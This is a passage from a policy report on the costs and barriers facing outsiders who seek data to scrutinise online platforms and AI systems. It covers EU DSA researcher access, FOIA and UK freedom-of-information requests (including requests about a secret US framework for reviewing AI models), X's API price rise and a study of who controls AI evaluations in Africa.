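For non-public data, the Act takes the decision away from the platform. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a regulator that handles applications, and a researcher whom the responsible coordinator approves is called a vetted researcher. The detailed rules are in a "delegated act", a supplementary regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2025. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025) describes most of the procedure:

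1. The researcher applies through an EU website, the DSA Data Access Portal. Each application covers one platform and must show that the researcher meets seven conditions.
2. Researchers in the EU can send the application to the coordinator in their own country, which gives an initial opinion and forwards it. They can also apply directly to the coordinator where the platform is based.
3. The coordinator where the platform is based makes the decision. It has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, but can take longer if it explains why and sets a new date.
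4. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", which specifies the data, the date and the method of access.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger the service's security or confidential information such as trade secrets.
6. The researcher receives the data by secure transfer or analyzes it inside a protected computer system run by the platform or a third party.

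More steps may follow the objection before the researcher gets the data. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide by the Irish law firm Matheson, lists mediation and the signing of agreements. It adds that a platform that thinks the researcher should get no data at all may need to challenge the request by appealing under Ireland's Broadcasting Act. The regulator can also withdraw access later if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

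Under Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), as updated by the Law Reform Commission, a platform must provide access to data once the regulator has issued a request. This puts the person seeking data in a much stronger position than an evaluator who has to negotiate with OpenAI over what to see.

Applicants have to specify data that they have never seen. The delegated act requires platforms to publish catalogues of the data they hold, and researchers can also request data that the catalogues omit. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller, describes the catalogues so far as "underdeveloped and highly superficial". Researchers therefore risk requesting data that doesn't exist, or asking too broadly and being refused for requesting unnecessary data.

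### What happened to one of the first applications?

Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi were part of a team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar at two Dutch universities. The team wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams on TikTok may have helped candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Commission was already investigating TikTok over election risks. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work, so they were better prepared than most applicants.

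They asked for some public posts that were hard to get through TikTok's faulty API. They also asked for non-public material, including data on how people shared videos outside TikTok, content that users had reported, and the company's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules.

The team applied through the Dutch coordinator on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. Goanta and Iamnitchi report in *If at first you don't succeed* that Coimisiún na Meán, which decides on requests for TikTok data, refused the application on February 19, 2026, after 114 days. The application had failed five of the seven conditions.

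| Condition | The regulator's finding |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a research organization | Not proved |
| Independent of commercial interests | Not explained enough |
| Discloses funding | No failure reported |
| Can keep the data secure and confidential | Not sufficiently proved |
| Needs this data for this period | Not justified enough |
| Studies systemic risk in the EU | No failure reported |
| Will publish results free of charge | Unclear what the team could publish without breaching data protection |

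The first failure occurred because the researchers had submitted documents that weren't in English or Irish, even though all three worked full-time at universities. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* states that the Irish authority assesses only material in its official languages. The same page encourages EU researchers to apply through their home coordinator, as this team did, but the Dutch coordinator's opinion wasn't binding, and the team learned that Irish law governed the whole procedure.

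The more substantial failures were in the security and data plans, which the team had written to the standard that had won it research grants. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that this was the wrong model because an Article 40 application asks a public authority for a legal order that a company can challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Two universities that apply together may also need a contract setting out who is liable if data leaks.

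They think the burden of proof is "incredibly high" partly for good reason, because the data can expose Europe's "deepest vulnerabilities", so they don't see the regulator as simply obstructive. They might object to the safeguards as researchers, but they would be disappointed as citizens if there weren't any. They also blame themselves for applying too early, and point out that a weak application takes up space in a queue where other researchers are waiting.

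This defense is convincing for data about individuals. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users that a university researcher's app had collected. The defense is less convincing for TikTok's internal guidelines, which a researcher could read without learning anything about a user. Coimisiún na Meán expects lighter safeguards for less sensitive data, but the applicant still has to meet all seven conditions.

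### How many researchers have applied, and has anyone succeeded?

Far fewer people have applied than the Irish regulator had reason to expect. In its 2025 survey, 103 of the 116 researchers planned to apply within a year of the opening. Together they expected to submit 602 applications, 448 of them in the first six months.

| Date | Known status |
|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 103 researchers expect to submit 602 applications in the first year |
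| October 28, 2025 | The portal opens |
| February 19, 2026 | Coimisiún na Meán refuses the TikTok application |
| May 19, 2026 | Coordinators have received 49 applications; nobody has access |
| September 16, 2026 | Still no approvals |

The May figure comes from the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026), which lists AI features among the main subjects of the applications. After almost seven months, all researchers together had filed about a ninth as many applications as the 103 survey respondents had expected to file in six. It is easy to say you plan to apply, and members of the same team may have counted the same planned application. But the gap is large enough to suggest that many researchers looked at the process and decided to wait or give up.

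*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) quotes a Commission official who said in May that regulators were getting closer to granting access after a difficult start. But in September Bruns reported that regulators still hadn't approved any application for non-public data. All 49 applications had been filed by May 19, so they would have passed the normal limit of 80 working days by about September 10, unless regulators had refused them or the researchers had withdrawn them.

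It is hard to tell how many fall into each group. The DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory's *DSA40 Data Access Tracker* collects reports of granted, rejected and pending requests, but only from researchers who volunteer them, and those who gave up partway through an application have little reason to do so.

### What did researchers expect to stop them?

The Irish survey asked about barriers several months before the process opened, so the answers describe expectations, not experience.

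| Expected barrier | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Finding secure funding | 58% |
| The application process | 47% |
| Meeting the compliance requirements | 45% |
| Legal, personal or safety repercussions of studying platforms | 43% |
| Lack of infrastructure and legal resources at their organization | 33% |

Only 16 percent had full funding for their planned applications. Pierri and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which funders want a team to have data before they pay for a project, but the team needs money to get through the application. Large institutions can pay their staff during the wait, which gives them an advantage over early-career and independent researchers.

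Among respondents, 74 percent reported access to legal services through their institutions, but only 39 percent had a secure processing environment, a locked-down computer system that the regulator may require for sensitive data. For researchers without one, regulators can have the platform or a third party host the data, although a researcher who works on the platform's system depends on the company under study.

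The fear of repercussions has some basis. During the pilot project, Pierri and colleagues met with several platforms, some of which alluded to legal action against researchers and nonprofits. Threats can also come from governments. A committee of the US House of Representatives has published documents naming European disinformation researchers, including people linked to DRI, and the United States has sanctioned some people and groups involved in enforcing the Act, according to Alvarado Rincón and colleagues.

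### Is this a slow start or a flawed design?

The lack of approvals looks mostly like a slow start. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the Irish guidance for applicants on February 20, one day after the regulator refused the Dutch team. The first applicants were therefore trying to meet standards that the regulator hadn't yet explained in detail. Later applicants can avoid the language mistake, copy successful security plans and get advice from groups such as GESIS, the German research institute where Weller works.

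Regulators also have a reason to be especially careful with the first approval, because a platform may challenge it in court and a defeat would weaken every later request. An official who waits for an application without weak points may be protecting the system, but the delay still hurts the applicants already waiting.

That explanation weakens with time. By September the Irish guidance was seven months old, and researchers who read it before applying in the spring should have been getting decisions.

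Other problems, such as the concentration of work in Ireland, will remain even if everyone becomes good at the procedure. In 2025 Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services that the Act's strictest rules then covered, including the seven that researchers most wanted to study. More staff would help, but one country's regulator would still decide most cases for the whole EU.

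Researchers must also apply separately for each platform. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X attracted the most interest in the survey, and a study comparing all five needs five approvals. If each application had an 80 percent chance of approval and the results were independent, the chance of getting all five would be about 33 percent (0.8^5). The real chance would probably be higher because one regulator would be judging five similar applications, but the chance of all five failing because of the same mistake would also be higher.

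Once approved, a team has to apply again if it wants to add a member, keep the data for longer or use it for a second project. University projects often last for years and lose staff, so this will affect many of them.

Vetted researchers may not share the data with anyone not covered by their application, including journal peer reviewers. The rule protects users, but it makes errors harder to catch and the findings easier for a platform to dismiss. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that highly sensitive research may need new forms of peer review. Letting reviewers inspect the data inside the secure system would pose little extra risk to users, but the current rules don't allow it.

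Delay is the most fundamental limit. If DRI had applied for non-public data on January 1, 2026, when its study period began, the regulator's decision would have been due in late April, after Hungary had voted. The vetted route can therefore show what a platform did during an election, but it will rarely help anyone respond while the election is happening. Public data could help people respond in time if platforms provided it promptly.

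ChatGPT will test the same limit. A researcher who applies in the first week of January 2027 can expect a decision around the end of April and data later. OpenAI may have replaced the model by then, although the researcher could still ask for records of how the old one behaved.

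## What do public records laws reveal about government AI, and at what price?

Public records laws give outsiders a right to documents that government agencies hold, such as contracts for AI systems, logs of their use and officials' conversations with chatbots. This right is enforceable in court, like the European right to platform data, but it covers only government and not companies such as OpenAI. An outsider can use it to get a company's information only if a government customer has a copy, and the agency may withhold that copy as the company's secret.

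The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* explains that the US federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and the laws of all 50 states presume that government records are open. Exemptions protect classified information, trade secrets, medical files and several other kinds of material. An agency must search for documents it already has, but doesn't have to write new ones or answer questions.

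### How does a request work?

The procedure differs between federal agencies, states and countries. The state example here is Virginia, where police quoted very different prices for license plate data.

| | US federal agencies | Virginia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a decision | 20 working days, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances | 5 working days, plus 7 if the agency needs them | 20 working days, or longer if the agency has to weigh the public interest |
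| Fees | Depend on who is asking | The agency's "actual cost" | Usually only copying and postage |
| If the search is very large | The agency can charge more or ask the requester to narrow the request | The agency can charge more | The agency can refuse |
| Appeal | To the agency, then a federal court | To a state court | To the agency, then the Information Commissioner, then a tribunal |

Federal agencies often miss their deadline. In the year to September 2025, they took an average of 49 days to answer a simple request, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). Appeals within the agencies took 94 days on average. Requesters can ask for faster processing if the matter is urgent, and the agency must decide within ten calendar days whether to expedite the request.

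When a federal agency misses its main deadline, the requester can go to court without appealing first. A requester who can't afford a lawyer can ask the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), a federal mediation office, for help. OGIS (2026) handled 6,061 cases that year and closed 99 percent of its cases within 90 days. It can't order an agency to release anything, though the British Information Commissioner can, and complaining to the Commissioner is free.

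### Who pays for 60 hours of searching?

Suppose a federal agency needs 60 hours to find its records on an AI system, at an illustrative $50 an hour. The bill depends on how the agency classifies the requester.

| Requester | Hours charged | Bill for the search |
|---|---|---|
| A company with a commercial purpose | 60 | $3,000 |
| An ordinary member of the public | 58 (the first two are free) | $2,900 |
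| An academic or a journalist | 0 | $0 |

The commercial requester would also pay for the time staff spend deciding what to withhold. Any requester may have to pay for copies, but the first 100 pages are free for all except commercial requesters.

The most important decision is whether the requester counts as a journalist. A newspaper reporter does, but a resident who writes a newsletter about police technology might have to argue for that status, with $2,900 at stake. Nonprofits can qualify too. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), which sought the government's rules for testing AI models, Protect Democracy argued that it should count as a news organization because it turns raw material into distinct work and distributes it to an audience. It also asked for a full fee waiver, which the law grants when disclosure would significantly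 help the public understand the government and the requester's interest isn't mainly commercial. In case both arguments failed, it agreed to pay up to $100, which would have covered four hours of searching in the example above, counting the two free ones.

A federal agency that misses its deadline generally cannot charge search fees, with exceptions for unusually large or difficult requests. Some requesters therefore wait longer but avoid those fees.

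Under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000, which covers most public bodies outside Scotland, an agency could refuse the same 60-hour search because of its cost. Agencies value staff time at a fixed £25 an hour, whatever it really costs, so the search would come to £1,500. Central government departments may refuse requests they estimate will cost more than £600, or 24 hours of work. For councils, police forces and most other bodies, the limit is £450, or 18 hours.

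For a search of 24 hours, an ordinary requester would pay a US agency $1,100 and a British department nothing. Beyond 24 hours, a British requester has no right to pay for more search time, although a department may agree to sell it. The department must also advise the requester on how to narrow the request. Splitting a large request into several small ones rarely works, because the department can add up the cost of similar requests from the same person within 60 working days.

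Only finding and extracting the information counts toward the British limit, so a British police force could not have counted the review and redaction that made up most of the James City County estimate. It could still have refused the request as "vexatious," a separate ground that covers extreme burdens as well as abusive behavior.

### What if the vendor has the answers?

American law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman carried out the best-known early test of whether records requests can reveal how government algorithms work. *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (Brauneis and Goodman, 2018) describes the 42 requests they filed in 23 states about six programs that make predictions for government. They chose widely used and well-reviewed programs, some from companies and others from nonprofits or partnerships with universities. They wanted to learn which policy judgments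 the programs contained and whether they were useful and fair.

Brauneis and Goodman almost never got enough information to tell. They concluded that missing records were a bigger obstacle than agencies' overly broad claims of trade secrecy. The governments had often never written down what they wanted an algorithm to do or how they had checked it, and hadn't obtained this information from the vendor. The professors also thought that the public could usually learn what it needed without seeing the code.

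Missing documents can matter more than secret code. For example, a child welfare agency might buy a program that scores reports of abuse from 1 to 20, and send an investigator to every family that scores 15 or more. Setting the threshold at 15 instead of 12 means fewer intrusive visits but more missed cases. If the vendor suggested 15 by phone and nobody at the agency recorded why, no records request can recover the reason at any price.

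Six popular programs can't represent all government algorithms, and the study predates the chatbots officials use now. But two law professors probably wrote better requests than most people would, so an ordinary resident might have learned even less.

Vendors' secrecy claims have been harder to defeat at the US federal level since *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for data on how much food stamp money individual stores received. Lower courts had allowed agencies to withhold such business information only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The US Supreme Court dropped that test and held that information is confidential at least when the company normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do so too. An AI vendor can meet both conditions by keeping its information private and getting a promise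 of confidentiality in its contract. British agencies, by contrast, have to weigh the public interest before they withhold a trade secret.

Some governments also promise to notify a vendor when someone requests records about it, so that the vendor can go to court before the government releases them. This is fair to vendors with real secrets, but it adds another party to the request and often delays it further.

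### What have recent requests about AI produced?

A small number of people are using records laws to ask about AI. Law Street Media's *FOIA Requesters Probe Trump Administration AI Moves* counted well over 100 such requests in part of one year, using a commercial database that covers only federal agencies that publish their request logs every month. Even if the real number were 50 times higher, requests about AI would make up well under 1 percent of all federal requests.

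Requests for officials' chatbot records have produced some of the most revealing results. In March 2025, *New Scientist* published ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, which it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts to appear on. Later that year, the cities of Everett and Bellingham in Washington state gave reporters from two public broadcasters thousands of pages of officials' ChatGPT logs.

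A similar request to the Pentagon has gone less well. On July 31, 2026, The War Horse, a nonprofit newsroom that covers the military, asked for records of how senior defense officials use generative AI. By September 15 it had received none and sued, according to its lawyers in Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership's Records*. The request covered officials from the defense secretary down to the assistant secretaries and key advisers. Searching their records takes far more work than searching one minister's account, and someone has to check every conversation for classified material. The Pentagon may therefore have had good reasons to need more than 20 working days. But the possibility of finding classified material also makes the records important, because one risk the newsroom wanted to investigate was officials entering secrets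 into commercial chatbots.

Among the AI records requests described so far, the highest prices are for records of two police systems, license plate cameras in Virginia and facial recognition in Massachusetts. Contracts and invoices are much cheaper to produce because they are short and contain few personal details to redact. An outsider can therefore often afford to learn that an agency bought an AI system and what it cost, but not how officers used it.

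### Do fees pay for the service?

Fees cover almost none of the cost of federal FOIA work. According to the Department of Justice, agencies spent $661 million on this work in the 2025 fiscal year and collected $2.5 million in fees, or 0.38 percent of the cost. For each request they closed, agencies spent around $404 and collected about $1.54. The government spent about 20 times as much on FOIA litigation as it collected in fees.

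Fees don't openly stop many federal requests either. Agencies closed about 7,500 requests, or 0.46 percent, for fee-related reasons. If those requests were average in cost, closing them saved the government about $3 million, slightly more than it collected in fees. If they were ten times as expensive as average, which is plausible for requests large enough to attract a fee, the saving was $30 million. By this rough calculation, federal fees save more money by reducing demand than they bring in, but both effects are small.

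These totals, however, are a poor measure of whether fees deter requests about AI. The Department of Homeland Security receives 60 percent of all federal requests, many of them from immigrants who need their own files, so the totals would barely change even if a fee deterred every large request about AI. They also exclude people who saw the fee rules and never filed a request, and some people who withdrew a request may have done so because of the price.

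Fees can matter far more at state and local agencies, which don't have to follow the federal rules for journalists. Culpeper's police quoted a newsroom a fee but collected nothing, because the newsroom withdrew its request. When nobody pays the quoted fee, the agency recovers no costs and only avoids the work, so "cost recovery" is a weak defense of prices that few requesters can afford.

For federal requests, delay seems to be the larger deterrent. The Department of Education, which took 171 days on average to answer a simple request, reported 3,916 requests as processed in fiscal 2025. Blutstein (2026) notes in *FOIA News* that requesters had withdrawn 1,508 of them, or 39 percent. Across the government, the share was under 2 percent. Another possible explanation, besides slow answers, is that agencies sometimes ask people to confirm that they still want the records and close the request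 if they don't reply. In August 2025 the Energy Department told everyone whose request dated from before October 2024 to email it if they were still interested, according to *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025), a Federal News Network news roundup. A requester who missed the notice could lose their place in the queue after waiting most of a year.

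Full releases have also become rarer. Agencies fully granted 16 percent of requests in fiscal 2023 and 12 percent in 2024, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024*. In 2025 the figure fell to 9.5 percent. Outright denials based on exemptions remained uncommon, at 3 percent. Another 38 percent of requests ended in a partial release, and 30 percent turned up no records.

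### Why are agencies so slow?

Agencies have a strong case that they are overloaded. From fiscal 2024 to 2025, federal FOIA requests rose 14 percent to 1.7 million, while full-time-equivalent FOIA staff fell 14 percent to about 4,800. The remaining staff closed about 339 requests each, up from 266 a year earlier. Even so, agencies received about 72,000 more requests than they closed, and the backlog grew by nearly the same number, to 339,671.

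These figures make it less likely that lazy officials are causing the delays. But the government as a whole is still responsible for the delays, since it decides how many people to employ.

Requesters also create some of the work by asking broadly. They often ask for "any records" about a subject, including text messages, voicemail and the names of everyone copied on an email, because they don't know which documents exist and fear missing one. The agency then has to search for all of it, and one such request to the Virginia State Police turned up over 900,000 emails. Better descriptions of what agencies hold would let people make narrower requests.

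Chatbots could make this worse, because a person can now produce a long, legally fluent request in a minute and send it to 50 agencies, each of which may have to search for days. The federal summary doesn't include a count of requests written with chatbots. Homeland Security accounts for just over half of the latest increase, which suggests that demand for immigration files explains more of it than AI does. A chatbot can also help a first-time requester name the right office and ask a precise question, which saves everyone time.

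Agencies are also trying out AI to search for and sort requested records. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated public records requests for more than a decade, considers it low-risk to use AI to acknowledge requests and remove duplicates. He wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the Justice Department still hadn't issued guidance on using AI for this work, though an advisory subcommittee called for such guidance in 2024.

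### The secret rules for testing AI models

In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced AI models before release. It would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days and identify "trusted partners," organizations that would also get early access. Around the same time, officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Gizmodo summarized. In early August, the White House said the framework was finished, but officials told a handful of technology companies that they wouldn't publish it, Semafor reported.

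Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed requests with four agencies on August 7 for the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal basis. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a new clearinghouse where the government and industry share information on security flaws. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026), a sworn statement by the lawyer who filed the requests, describes the first weeks. The table combines that account with later events.

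| Date in 2026 | What happened | Friction or refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| August 17 | The Office of the National Cyber Director says it will need more than 20 days because of "limited resources" | Friction |
| August 17 | The White House science office says it can't accept requests sent as attachments | Friction |
| September 1 | The Treasury and a Commerce Department bureau still haven't acknowledged the request; no agency has ruled on fees; Protect Democracy sues | Friction |
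| By September 15 | The government produces 132 pages, and Protect Democracy narrows its request | Partial release |
| October 30 | The government withholds all 30 records that it found on the narrowed request | Refusal |

Until the end of October, the government had given Protect Democracy few explanations that it could dispute. The group could object to the agencies' delay, and it sued when they missed the ten-day deadline for deciding whether the matter was urgent. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) notes that a law firm represented the group. A resident with the same questions and no lawyer would probably have kept waiting.

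The lawsuit seems to have sped up the release. No agency had released anything in the 25 days before it, and the 132 pages arrived within about two weeks. They revealed little, and Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the framework had been revealed only "very partly." If suing gets a faster answer, agencies under pressure will respond to people with lawyers first, and everyone else will wait longer.

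Delay was especially harmful here because the records concerned a decision Congress was about to make. GOLD EAGLE appeared to rely on a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, which would expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed it. El-Mallawany said that on an ordinary timetable the records would arrive after the debate over renewal had ended.

#### What did the government withhold?

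The refusal letter included an index describing each record. According to Bot Mutiny, a small news site, the index lists the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft executive order, and 28 messages, mostly emails, telling AI labs which trusted partners could use a model before release. The records total 60 pages, and the government said it couldn't separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite an agreement it made with Protect Democracy in September.

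The government justified withholding the framework itself by citing national security, the 2015 cybersecurity law and an exemption for privileged material, such as presidential communications and internal deliberations. It withheld the messages partly because it had derived the names of the trusted partners from AI companies' confidential customer lists. The trade-secret problem that local governments face with their vendors therefore now arises at the White House too, in a case where the public wants to know whom the government favored.

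Some of these grounds look open to challenge. The national security exemption covers only properly classified records. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the president's order explicitly classified the process for measuring models' cyber abilities, but not the framework. In August the White House reportedly acknowledged that the framework wasn't classified, according to El-Mallawany. The government may have classified it since, which federal rules allow even after someone requests the record, if a senior official is involved. Judges also tend to defer to agencies on national security, so a challenge could easily fail.

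The argument for withholding customer lists may be weaker. The exemption for business information protects what the government obtains from a company, and a court might see a list of organizations that officials cleared for access as a record of the government's own decision. But publishing the names could help hackers identify which organizations have early access to a model that is good at finding security flaws.

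De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical details should stay classified but argues that the government could state which abilities trigger a review. It could also release yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, De Mooy argues. De Mooy compares the framework to export controls, for which the government has long published the thresholds while keeping its assessment methods secret. Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework.

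Protect Democracy asked for the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, but the index listed nothing described that way. An outsider can't tell whether the search missed the terms or the government never wrote any down, as with many of the algorithms that Brauneis and Goodman studied.

As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons. The refusal gives a judge specific claims about specific documents to examine, which the emails about limited resources and attachments did not, but contesting those claims takes more legal work. Protect Democracy may recover its lawyers' fees if it wins. If it loses, it will have paid for a lawsuit without learning what the seven pages contain.

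## How much outside scrutiny do these costs prevent?

Nobody can count the studies that prices, delays and legal risk have prevented, because a study that never starts leaves no record. The public knows about WHRO's dropped request in Culpeper only because the newsroom asked for a price and then reported it. A reporter who heard about that price and decided not to ask another police force for its logs would not appear in any statistics.

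The best evidence comes from research on social media. In 2023 Twitter (now X) began charging for data that it had given academics for free, and several groups of researchers have tried to measure the effects.

### What can each kind of evidence show?

Surveying researchers about which projects they dropped and why turns up cases that no database contains, but the people who lost the most have the strongest reason to answer. Suppose a price rise disrupts 300 out of 1,000 researchers. If 30 percent of the disrupted group and 10 percent of the others reply, 56 percent of the 160 replies will report disruption, although the true share is 30 percent. The survey is more useful for estimating a minimum. If 30 people say they cancelled a study, probably at least about 30 studies were cancelled.

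Counting publications before and after a change avoids the problem of who replies to a survey, but it requires guessing how many papers would have appeared without the change. Papers also often come out a year or more after their authors collected the data.

A count of who publishes can show whether most of the work comes from a few rich institutions, but it can't show whether people who didn't publish lacked money or interest.

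### X ends free access

Until 2023, academics could download 10 million posts a month from Twitter for free, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. *The Rise and Fall of Twitter Data in Urban Analytics* (Smith, Gould and Manley, 2025) lists the two cheaper paid plans that followed. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for access to such data, gave the price of the most expensive plan in a letter that Common Dreams published (2023).

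| Plan | Posts per month | Price per month |
|---|---|---|
| Academic access, until 2023 | 10 million | Free |
| Basic | 10,000 | $100 |
| Pro | 1 million | $5,000 |
| Enterprise | Up to about 200 million | $42,000 to $210,000 |

One urban study that Smith and colleagues mention used 11 million posts. Downloading that many took little more than a month under the old program, but would take 11 months and cost $55,000 on the Pro plan.

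Researchers surveyed by the Coalition before the change listed over 250 projects that it would put at risk. In September 2023 the Coalition surveyed researchers again at Reuters' request, and 167 replied. Sheila Dang of Reuters reported that 30 projects had been cancelled, 47 had stalled, 27 had moved to other platforms and 47 were continuing. The changes at X had therefore disrupted 104 of 151 projects, or 69 percent. The survey went to the Coalition's own members and to academic mailing lists, so the percentage is probably too high for Twitter research as a whole, and the count of 30 cancellations is more reliable.

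X had also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate two months earlier, and Dang reported that 104 of the 167 respondents were worried about legal action. But Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey, put the share at about half in CJR's *Q&A* (2023). *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) reports that Twitter had threatened to sue researchers who didn't delete their old datasets. Most respondents named the API changes as their reason for cancelling or pausing work, but a researcher who could have found the money might still have stopped for fear of being sued.

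#### Fewer papers, but how many fewer?

In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues (2024) searched eight databases and found 33,306 studies from 2006 to 2024 that used Twitter data. The number of studies had typically grown by 25 percent a year. According to an online summary of the paper, it grew by 0.6 percent in 2023 and fell by 13 percent in 2024.

The size of the loss depends on what would have happened otherwise. The 2024 total is about 12 percent lower than if the number had stayed at its 2022 level, and 44 percent lower than if it had kept growing by 25 percent a year.

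The lower end looks more plausible for at least one field. Smith and colleagues examined 1,409 papers that used social media to study cities, and found that the use of Twitter data had begun to decline before the new prices. They say the causes are unclear and suggest that researchers may also have been losing interest in the platform. But Murtfeldt and colleagues note that much of the research published in 2024 probably used data from before the change, so the full effect would come later. Their count also ends well before the European Commission made X promise better access in 2026.

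*Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) explains that many researchers use platform data to study society, not the platform. A paper that uses posts to map a flood, for example, doesn't hold X to account. The totals for Twitter research therefore greatly overstate how much of it was scrutiny of the company, and a drop in papers isn't the same as a drop in outside scrutiny.

Some of the lost work was scrutiny in the strict sense, however. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) examined whether Twitter enforced its own ad rules. The researchers identified ads by a label in the API data, but they lost both the label and their free access partway through the project. Botometer, an Indiana University tool for detecting automated accounts, stopped working because it depended on the API. Lukito told CJR that Elon Musk had cited Botometer when arguing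 about how many bots Twitter had.

The projects that moved to other platforms are harder to classify, because researchers still studied the subject but not on the original platform. One researcher was studying how people on X discuss rape and switched to another site because of the legal risk and doubts about data collected without the API.

#### CrowdTangle

Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. We can learn less from this case because the main survey took place three months earlier and could only record respondents' predictions. *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) reports that 32 of 36 respondents, who wanted Meta to keep the tool, expected the closure to hinder their work.

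Eleven of the survey's respondents had applied for access to Meta's replacement, the Content Library, and four had received it. Commercial news organizations couldn't use it at all.

### From social media to AI models

X's price rise is a better guide to how much scrutiny fees prevent for long AI agent tests than for cheap tests. The $36,000 estimated earlier for 3,000 agent tasks is close to one month of X's cheapest Enterprise plan, which nearly every researcher Dang interviewed said they couldn't afford. The comparison is poor for cheap tests because the model fees for 3,000 short questions are only $192, and because AI developers have always sold access, whereas X went from free to thousands of dollars a month.

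The kind of evidence differs too. Testers can generate new evidence about a model by querying it, but nobody can recreate what millions of people posted during an election. The closest equivalent for AI is the record of what users ask chatbots and how the chatbots respond. Outsiders never had free access to those records, so there is no earlier period to compare with, and a survey could not list projects that ended because access was lost.

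AI researchers also have a substitute that Twitter researchers lacked, because they can download some capable models and run them without a company's permission. This helps maintain the amount of research, but does less to maintain scrutiny. A team that studies an open model because the strongest closed one is too expensive or risky to test has made a choice similar to that of the researcher who left X. Its paper may be excellent but reveal little about the product most people use.

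The comparison with platforms applies best to the fragility of voluntary access. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) notes that platforms that offer data voluntarily can change or end the service whenever they like, which can disrupt projects already under way. AI developers have the same power, and OpenAI has already closed fine-tuning to new users.

### Who can evaluate AI independently?

In their November 2026 study of twelve African projects, Adan and colleagues look directly at AI and examine who controls the tests that do happen. They searched academic databases, reports and code repositories for projects, found over 200 candidate sources, and assessed 47 in detail. Three people coded each project separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

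The central distinction is between design authority, which is the power to decide what to test and how to score it, and infrastructure authority, which is control of the computing, data, funding and model access that the test needs. Sorting the projects by who held each kind produced three groups.

| Group | Who designed the evaluation? | Who controlled the resources? | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
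|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, or outsiders with some African input | Outsiders | 4 | None or minimal; not assessed for two projects in which no African author had a design or analysis role |
| Dependent innovation | African teams | Outsiders, or nobody because the project ran no models | 5 | Partial; for the two that ran no models, only over their own analysis |
| Constrained independence | African teams | African teams, fully or partly | 3 | High for two, partial for one |

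The two projects with high independence were small. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied how much recorded speech a model needs to learn two African languages. The work used about 20 hours of computing on high-end chips, which a foundation grant paid for. A South African team built SAfriSenti, a collection of over 115,000 tweets in five languages, on university computers and paid cloud services. The team had no outside funding and relied on volunteers to label the tweets. Independent work is possible on a small budget if the subject allows it. But on X's Basic plan, collecting that many tweets would take a year and cost $1,200, a new expense for a team with no grant.

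Money isn't the only barrier to outside scrutiny. In one of the extractive projects, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study that a team in Barcelona designed and ran. The model needed only one consumer-grade graphics card, so hardware costs don't explain why the hospitals were kept out of the analysis. Adan and colleagues point instead to expertise, institutional capacity and authority over the evaluation.

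To find out whether the pattern was specific to poorer countries, the researchers also coded three joint tests that an international network of government AI institutes held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The network had ten members and one skipped the last test, which left 29 records of who did what. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Neither Kenya nor Canada, a rich country, has any documented model runs in the three tests.

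Canada's case weakens the idea that a lack of money determines who runs the tests. However, Canada may have chosen to concentrate on translation and analysis, and the documents don't show whether it did. They also give little information about the first exercise, because its report named only the three leading institutes.

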